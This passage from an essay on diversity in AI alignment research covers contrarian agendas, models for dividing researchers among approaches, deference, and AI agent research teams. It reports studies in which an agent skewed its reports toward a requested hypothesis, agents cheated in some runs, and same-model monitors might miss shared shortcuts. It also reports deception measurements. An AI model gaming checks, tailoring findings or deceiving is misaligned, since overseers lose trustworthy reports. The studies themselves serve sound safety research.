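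Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, which he thought left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else. This might make sense with decades to spare, but he believed time was short and preferred to work on the question himself. Conjecture planned no further cohorts of *Refine*, which the AI Alignment Forum now describes in the past tense. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes an intensive alignment seminar in 2026 that took up parts of the idea. Participants mostly taught one another and looked for new ways to frame the problem.

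### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, began its "neglected approaches" program in 2023. It reasoned that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible approaches to alignment, so overlooked ideas could be worth testing even if each one was unlikely to work. In a survey the company published in 2024, the alignment researchers who answered generally didn't think the field was on track to solve the problem in time. Their view is a reason to explore more approaches, but it isn't evidence for any particular neglected idea.

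The company doesn't commit to one agenda. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, its staff look for good but overlooked ideas, work with theorists who could use engineers, and build prototypes. One result is a training method called self-other overlap, inspired by research on empathy. It trains a model to have similar internal activity when processing text about itself and text about someone else.

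In the company's experiments, a model had to decide whether to tell a burglar which room held the more valuable object. The method reduced deceptive answers from about 74 to 17 percent in a small language model, and by more in two larger ones. The result is encouraging for a strange idea, but misleading a burglar when prompted is very different from hiding one's goals from testers.

The program was still active in 2025, though outsiders may not have followed it closely. The first version of the review listed three of its outputs with correct links but invented titles, and cited a critique that didn't exist. A commenter from the program pointed out the errors and supplied the real titles. Such errors could have occurred in any entry, but few people were likely to catch them in an obscure one.

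AE Studio's approach avoids some of Refine's difficulties. Nobody has to invent a new theory of alignment in three months, and an engineer can prototype an idea she thinks has a 5% chance of being right, then drop it if it fails. But the approach favors ideas that engineers can try out on current models, so somebody who thinks current models are the wrong thing to study would get little from it.

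### The case for contrarian work

AI alignment is a young field whose researchers disagree about what success would look like, so its popular research agendas are less likely to be right than those of an established science. A few funders and training programs influence many of its researchers. Some experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* said the AI safety community had been too insular or had too little independent thought, although others complained that it had put people off with weird or extreme views.

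Shared training matters because it can lead everyone to make the same mistake. Suppose a field has ten agendas, each with a 20 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 11 percent. But suppose all ten assume that dangerous AI will resemble today's language models, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. If each agenda has a 40 percent chance of success when the assumption is true and none when it is false, each still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten fail rises to just over 50 percent.

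An eleventh agenda of the same kind, also with a 20 percent chance, would raise the field's chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points. An agenda with only a 5 percent chance that doesn't depend on the assumption would raise it by about 2.5 points. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a contrarian can agree with her colleagues that her agenda will probably fail and still add twenty times as much as she would by joining them.

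Daniel Filan, one of the experts interviewed, said that not long ago many people expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because it was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. He suggested that the field might now be making the same mistake with language models.

The argument supports agendas that reject a shared assumption, but not those that are unusual only in some other way, such as using unfamiliar vocabulary for a familiar method.

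### The case against

Most unorthodox ideas fail, and usually nobody records the failures. A low chance of success is acceptable if the idea would matter a great deal if it worked and a few months' work would test it. But an agenda that has a 1 percent chance of success and needs twenty people for ten years is much harder to justify.

The field also has few people to spare. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for safety and alignment work, and notes that MATS, a large training program, has supported only several hundred scholars since 2021. A researcher who takes up a contrarian agenda may be leaving a team that could have used her. But the paper also considers IT consulting firms, which employ very large numbers of people, as a source of competent engineers. If newcomers from other fields take up contrarian agendas, the established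 ones lose fewer researchers.

Fringe work may also get too little criticism. A researcher at a large laboratory hears about a flaw in her experiment within days, but someone working alone on a mathematical theory of agency may not hear about one for years, especially if few people understand the theory and most of them helped develop it. Shimi noticed this problem in 2022, when even established researchers got little feedback on the AI Alignment Forum. A funder could reduce the problem by paying a skeptic to study the work for a month, which is much cheaper than funding the work for another year.

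If a field rewards people simply for being different, some will choose strange ideas that don't address the problem. A better approach is to help researchers who understand the difficulties follow their own reasoning, and to give them extra support when it leads to neglected areas.

### When time is short

Many researchers think dangerous AI may arrive within years. If so, it seems sensible to put everyone on the most promising agenda. Kitcher's formula supports this in some cases.

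The earlier example had 100 researchers and two methods that couldn't both succeed, with ceilings of 0.8 and 0.2. The best split was 64 to 36 when k, which measures how much each person contributes, was 0.05. If a deadline leaves only a fifth of the time, k falls to 0.01. Putting everyone on the favorite then succeeds 51 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the 64 to 36 split.

The minority method should get somebody only if kN is greater than ln(p1/p2). Here kN is 1 and ln(p1/p2) is 1.386, so it should get nobody. With so little time, even 100 people don't bring the favorite close to its ceiling, so the last person to join it still adds about 0.3 percentage points, while the first person on the minority method would add only 0.2.

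The conclusion changes with the assumptions. The table gives the results for 100 researchers.

| Assumptions | Everyone on the favorite | 64 to 36 split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time (k = 0.05) | 79% | 93% | 64:36 |
| Short deadline (k = 0.01) | 51% | 44% | 100:0 |
| Short deadline, and both methods can succeed | 51% | 42% | 100:0 |
| Short deadline, ceilings of 0.5 and 0.4 | 32% | 36% | 61:39 |
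| Short deadline, AI makes work on the favorite five times as productive | 79% | 83% | 67:33 |
| Short deadline, AI makes work on the other method five times as productive | 51% | 55% | 80:20 |

If the two methods succeed or fail independently, variety looks slightly worse, because the minority method sometimes succeeds when the majority method does too. But Shimi expected a solution to combine pieces from several approaches. If alignment requires both methods to succeed, putting everyone on one is certain to fail. The best split is then 50 to 50, whatever the ceilings, although it succeeds only 2.5 percent of the time in this example.

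The deadline argument also requires that one agenda be clearly better than the others. When the ceilings are 0.5 and 0.4, researchers should split between the two agendas even if time is short. Many alignment researchers would rank their own agenda first, so an appeal to urgency can easily become an argument that everyone should join the speaker's team.

Uncertainty about the deadline weakens the argument more. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.01. The 64 to 36 split then succeeds 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for assigning everyone to the favored method. At least one person should work on the minority method if there is more than about a 9 percent chance that the field has enough time, and few people can honestly claim to be sure enough that time is short to rule that out.

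The size of the field matters as much as the time left, because the formula depends on k times N. If a field grows from 100 to 500 people while the time left shrinks to a fifth, it should divide its people in the same proportions as before. This assumes that the newcomers are as good as the existing researchers, which may not be true in a field growing that fast.

A short deadline is also harder on agendas that need many people to get started. Suppose an agenda produces nothing until it has received 60 person-years of work. With four years left, 15 people are enough, so a field of 100 can support six such agendas. With one year left, an agenda needs 60 people, and the field can support only one. A lone contrarian would achieve nothing before the deadline, however good her idea was. She might do better to spend the year looking for an experiment that would persuade others to join her.

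AI tools that do part of the research have the opposite effect to a deadline. If they made researchers five times as productive at everything, k would return to 0.05 and the field should again divide 64 to 36. If they helped only with the favorite, a third of the researchers should still work on something else, because the rest could bring the favorite near its ceiling. This may be the most realistic case, since current tools are probably better at running standard experiments than at developing an unfamiliar theory. The calculation treats AI as a tool that makes each person faster, so it doesn't cover AI agents that choose their own research, which might all choose the same thing.

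### Independent impressions and deference

A newcomer has to form her own opinion of the agendas while people with far more experience tell her conflicting things. Many effective altruists and alignment researchers recommend keeping two estimates. Her independent impression is what she would think if she ignored whether other people agree with her, though she may use any of their arguments that she understands. Her all-things-considered view also takes into account what other people think and how far she trusts them. An independent impression is close to what Zach Barnett calls inclination.

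Other people can learn more from a researcher who separates her own impression from the view she reaches after deferring to others. Suppose a senior researcher gives an agenda a 10 percent chance, while nine junior researchers have studied it themselves and independently put it at 40 percent. Each junior gives the senior researcher's opinion four times the weight of her own and ends up at 16 percent. If all ten report these figures to a funder, she hears that ten people think the agenda will probably fail, but she has mostly heard the senior researcher's opinion ten times. If the juniors reported their own impressions instead, she would see that nine people disagree with him. She could still decide that he knows better, but she would know there was a disagreement to ask him about.

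In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, the interviewer asked experts to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others, which makes the disagreements he found more informative. Their answers might have been more similar if he had asked for their all-things-considered views.

Independent impressions are often less independent than they sound. If one mentor taught nine junior researchers and chose which arguments they read, all nine may have made the same mistake. Reporting impressions keeps people from counting one opinion repeatedly, but it can't undo the effects of a shared education. Listeners may also mistake an impression for the speaker's real belief, so speakers should say which one they are giving.

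A researcher's own impression is more useful to her colleagues than her all-things-considered view, but she should use the latter if she has to bet on whether an agenda will succeed. To choose what to work on, she also needs to know how much she would add, which depends on what everyone else is doing. If her impression is 0.4 and her all-things-considered credence is 0.16, she can reasonably spend two years on a neglected agenda without having to persuade herself that the senior researcher is wrong.

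There are good reasons to defer to senior researchers on many questions. They remember what people have already tried, including failures that nobody published. They may spot a flaw in ten minutes that would take a newcomer a year to find. A newcomer also tends to overrate an agenda because she has heard the arguments for it but not yet the objections.

Much of the usual case for trusting experts is missing in alignment research. Christensen's meteorologists know how often each of them has predicted rain correctly, but no one has a record of successfully aligning systems more capable than people, so nobody can check a senior researcher's judgment that way. Senior researchers also disagree with one another, so a newcomer who wants to defer has to choose whom to defer to, often based on who trained her or whose work she read first.

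Senior researchers' authority probably varies with the question. A senior researcher who says that a proof contains an error, or that three teams have already tried an experiment, is usually worth believing and can often show the newcomer why. Her estimate that a whole agenda has a 2 percent chance of mattering rests on a view of the future that equally experienced colleagues may reject. A newcomer could reasonably accept the first kind of judgment at once and treat the second as one opinion among several. But if the newcomer seriously tries to answer a specific objection and can't, she should become less confident in her agenda and probably change the work too.

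### Research that could harm others

A contrarian who spends two years on a mistaken theory mostly loses her own time and her funder's money. Some actions, however, put other people at risk and can't be undone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model so that anyone can run it, or describing a method that would help others build more capable systems before anyone can control them. A researcher may sincerely believe that such an action will improve safety while most of her colleagues think it will do harm.

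The arguments for standing firm don't apply to such cases. A field benefits when one person tests an unlikely idea because everyone else can learn from the result, even if the idea fails, but releasing a dangerous model exposes everyone to the consequences.

The danger also grows with the number of people who could act. Suppose ten laboratories could each release something harmful, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because a single laboratory's mistake decides the outcome for everyone. If the laboratories agreed to release it only when at least six of them approved, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000. The real chance would be higher, since people in the same field tend to make the same mistakes, but still much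 lower than if each laboratory decided alone.

A voting rule like this can also block something good. The same ten laboratories might wrongly reject a release that would have helped safety research, even if a dissenter among them rightly supported it. She can go on arguing for it, look for a less risky version, or ask for an outside review. She should generally not go ahead alone, because someone making a mistake would feel just as confident.

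Some cases are less clear, because ordinary safety research can also have side effects. Jha and colleagues' example, a method that stops models from making things up, helps users but could also make a dangerous system more capable. A researcher can't consult the whole field on every paper, but she can ask a few people who disagree with her whether the work might backfire, and wait for their answers before she publishes anything that others could misuse.

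## Research communities made of AI agents

Companies have begun to hand parts of alignment research to AI agents, programs built on a language model that can write code, run experiments and choose what to try next. Often many copies of one model work at once. Human researchers who had the same mentor may share some mistakes, and copies of a model may share more because they all learned the same things in training.

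Suppose nine agents each answer a hard question wrongly 30 percent of the time, and the group goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistake, the group is wrong 30 percent of the time, no better than a single agent. Now suppose that a gap in their shared training misleads all nine in 15 percent of cases, and that the rest of their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 16 percent of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring this below 15 percent.

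The operator of a group of AI agents can decide how much they disagree, a power that no research field has over its members. An agent told to spend a week on an unlikely method doesn't need to believe in it and has no career to lose. The operator can also end the disagreement when it stops being useful. Kitcher imagined a philosopher-monarch who assigns chemists to theories, and an operator can realistically fill that role.

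In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) describe three ways to make agents differ. An operator can add randomness to a model's choice of words, so that copies explore different answers. The operator can also give the copies different instructions, asking one to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. Or the group can combine models with different training data or designs. They expect this last method to do the most to keep agents from making the same mistakes.

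### One adviser for a whole field

Human researchers can start to resemble copies of one another if they all take advice from the same AI system. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulate a field in which this happens. They call a field an epistemic monoculture when all its members do research in the same way. In the simulation, a rule stands in for the AI system.

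A hundred research teams search an NK landscape, in which the value of one choice depends on others. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no choices about its method. If the teams were looking for a drug, ten of these might be computational, such as which machine learning model to use, and the AI can advise on them. It can't advise on the other ten, such as which animals to test the drug on. In the main version, each team has the expertise to change only ten of its 20 choices by itself. In each round a team does one of three things:

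1. With a probability of 10 percent, it looks at the most successful team it has links to and copies that team's whole approach if it is better.
2. Otherwise it may ask the AI, and it takes the advice if the advice would improve its results.
3. If it does neither, it changes one of its own choices at random and keeps the change if it helps.

In the basic version, the AI advises every team to adopt the ten computational choices of whichever team is currently doing best. Across all settings, this reduced the variety of the teams' approaches by 25 percent on average.

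The loss of variety was harmful only in some settings. The advice improved the final results when at least 80 percent of what determined a choice's value was in the same half of the problem as that choice, and when teams asked the AI only occasionally. When that share was 70 percent or lower, the advice at best did not help, and frequent use made the final results worse than in a field without AI.

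Fazelpour and colleagues identify two causes. In the first, teams adopt the leader's computational choices early and settle on an approach before anyone finds a better one. In the second, the leader's choices don't suit a team's other choices, so the team rejects the advice and wastes a round it could have spent on its own experiment. The risk was greatest for expert teams. Those that could change 15 choices by themselves gained early from the AI but often finished behind similar teams without it.

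The study tested two remedies:

| Advice | What the AI recommends | When it improved final results |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The best team's computational choices | Problem splits cleanly, moderate use |
| Randomized | Those of a random team from the top tenth | Problem splits cleanly, even with heavier use |
| Personalized | The one computational change that would help this team most | Most settings |

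Randomizing the advice kept teams from all copying one leader, but a randomly chosen leader's choices may suit a team just as badly. Personalized advice solved both problems, and when teams used it lightly, their approaches stayed as varied as they would have been without AI. It worked even better when teams ran their own experiments on the choices the AI couldn't help with.

The personalized adviser also knows exactly what every change would do for every team, which no real system does, so its advantage in the comparison comes partly from having better information. Fazelpour and colleagues say their results aren't a simple endorsement of personalization, which could also strengthen people's existing biases.

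Their teams also recognize bad advice at once and never adopt it. The simulation therefore leaves out the harm done when everyone follows the same mistaken suggestion, so it may understate the risks of uniform advice.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, tested a real system for suggesting research. They gave a language model short profiles of 24 AI researchers and asked it for one research idea for each. Four of the 24 received near-duplicates, all about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. The repetition was mild, and the four were two pairs working in the same areas.

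Xu and colleagues then built a system that writes several ideas for each researcher and avoids choosing any that closely resemble an idea already given to someone else. In a group of 95 researchers, this lowered the average similarity between an idea and its nearest match from 0.663 to 0.608, and the ideas fitted the researchers almost as well as before. A language model judged the fit, and nobody carried out the ideas.

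### Copies that argue and don't change their conclusions

Telling copies of a model to disagree makes their answers look more varied, but the variety may be superficial. Arman (2026) tested this in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* with groups of five copies of a model. Each group spent several turns discussing a false claim as if it were settled, such as the claim that eating only lemons can cure all cancers. The group then received an authoritative correction. Arman counted the group as recovering if it used the right key terms and a separate model judged that it had accepted the correction.

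Some groups discussed the claim freely. In others, each agent kept a fixed role, such as skeptic or defender of the conventional view. In the rest, the agents occasionally received an instruction to find a flaw in the consensus. It ended "Dissent is mandatory for this turn" and came either at random times or when the agents' answers had become unusually alike. Each cell of the table gives the share of 310 discussions in which the group recovered.

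| Condition | gpt-4o-mini | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Fixed roles throughout | 35.8% | not tested |
| Temporary dissent, random times | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Temporary dissent, when answers became alike | 61.6% | 26.1% |

With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, temporary dissent helped and permanent debate did harm, as one would expect if groups need transient diversity. Timing the dissent may have helped a little more, but the gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. With Google's gemini-2.5-flash, temporary dissent did not affect recovery, although the agents' answers became more varied after the instruction, as they did with gpt-4o-mini.

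The Gemini agents mostly obeyed the instruction without giving up the claim. One said lemons cure cancer by making the body alkaline, another said the acid cures it, and others proposed further mechanisms. In a sample taken after the instruction, 94 percent of Gemini's replies restated the false claim in a new form and 2 percent conceded that it was wrong. For gpt-4o-mini, the figures were 24 and 49 percent. A measure of how different the answers look doesn't distinguish restating the claim from conceding that it is wrong, so Arman recommends also reporting how often agents abandon a mistaken premise.

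The experiment favors dissent, since the consensus was always false and an instruction to attack it always pointed toward the truth. Each discussion also ended as soon as the group recovered, so the experiment did not test whether further compulsory dissent would have argued the agents out of the correct answer. Both models are small, and much more capable ones have appeared since, but the result is still a good reason to test a method of creating disagreement on each model before relying on it.

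### Variety among agents doing research

The agents in Arman's experiment only talked, but Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave agents a real research question, whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 human teams had tested the same question with identical data and reached widely differing estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the task and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

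Claude Code fitted 1,058 statistical models in its 20 runs, while Codex fitted 359 and the human teams fitted 342. The agents' estimates were broadly similar to the humans', and in all three groups most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents did not converge on a single way of doing the analysis.

That conclusion is fair for Claude Code but generous for Codex, which matched the humans mainly in the number of models it fitted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the methodological choices of two Codex models typically overlapped by 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for two human models or two Claude Code models. The two agents also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the humans (0.45 for Codex and 0.38 for Claude Code), although different companies built them. For example, both usually left out Eastern Europe, which a quarter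 of the human teams included.

A single instruction can also push many copies of an agent toward the same conclusion. In another set of runs, the agents had to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the number of its 20 reports that supported the hypothesis rose from two to 18. It often reached this verdict without first setting a rule for what would count as support. The number of supportive reports from Codex rose only from three to five. A reader who hadn't seen the prompt might take Claude Code's 18 supportive reports for independent confirmations.

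Anthropic has studied variety among agents working on alignment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker, error-prone model as its teacher. Scores ran from 0, where the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which shared their findings and code as they worked, reached 0.97 in five days.

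Those nine agents had each started from a different assigned research direction. Another nine chose their own and soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions. The group with assigned directions stayed more varied, improved faster and finished with a higher score. There was only one group of each kind, so luck may account for part of the difference, but the result fits Kitcher's view that a community does better when someone divides the labor.

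A later study found no such benefit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had groups of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents found effective methods for all ten. As their scores rose, the variety of methods they tried stayed roughly flat or fell slightly, and agents that explored more broadly did not do better.

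The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Wen and colleagues changed how varied the agents were, whereas Chen and colleagues measured variety that arose by itself. Chen and colleagues did start 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did no better than runs where the agents chose their own. But each of those runs began from one idea, so this doesn't test what happens when every agent gets a different one. In both studies, Claude sorted the methods into families or drew up the list of families, so the measurements may miss differences that Claude doesn't recognize.

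Shared errors are a more serious concern when copies check one another. In Chen and colleagues' study, a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor checked each method's code for rule violations before the agents could run it. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. But an agent and a monitor built on the same model could overlook the same shortcut, which would then be missing from the count. The study's benchmark, which was hidden from the agents, is a better safeguard because it doesn't rely on the monitor.

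### Should the agents be different models?

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI developers should build communities of differing systems instead of one very capable model. Many approaches to hard problems look promising but fail, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A system's training and design determine where it gets stuck, so a different system may be able to continue from there. Some systems could pursue wild ideas while cautious ones check them. Unlike people, programs don't find sustained disagreement tiring.

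On this view, asking a single model to criticize itself isn't enough, because the critic has the same gaps as the author. Arman's Gemini agents are a good example of this. They also count against another claim in the paper, that copies with different instructions can provide the benefits of real variety.

Singer and Garzino Demo base their case on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, on simulations and on the history of science, but they didn't test any AI teams. Some of this support is weak. They cite Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks, whose advantage came mostly from programming errors. They also say that small pockets of dissent kept the bacterial theory of ulcers alive, but Warren knew nothing of the earlier work when he noticed the bacteria.

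The strongest reply is that a different system helps only if it makes different mistakes and isn't much worse. Claude Code and Codex shared many habits, perhaps because their developers trained them on much of the same text. Adding different systems can also lower a group's accuracy. Suppose the best model is wrong 10 percent of the time, two others are each wrong 30 percent of the time, and their errors are all independent. A majority vote of the three is wrong about 13 percent of the time, so the group would do better to trust the best model.

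The answer changes if someone can check the results. When the three models search for a solution and anyone can recognize a correct one, the group fails only if all three fail. This happens less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the best model alone. Variety is therefore most useful on problems with a reliable test, such as the ones Anthropic's agents worked on. However, Anthropic also reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

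Much of alignment research has no reliable test. In those areas, a weaker model shouldn't outvote a better one, but it can still be useful, because when the two disagree, at least one is wrong and a person knows where to look. Copies of one model won't disagree about the mistakes they share, so comparing them won't reveal those mistakes.
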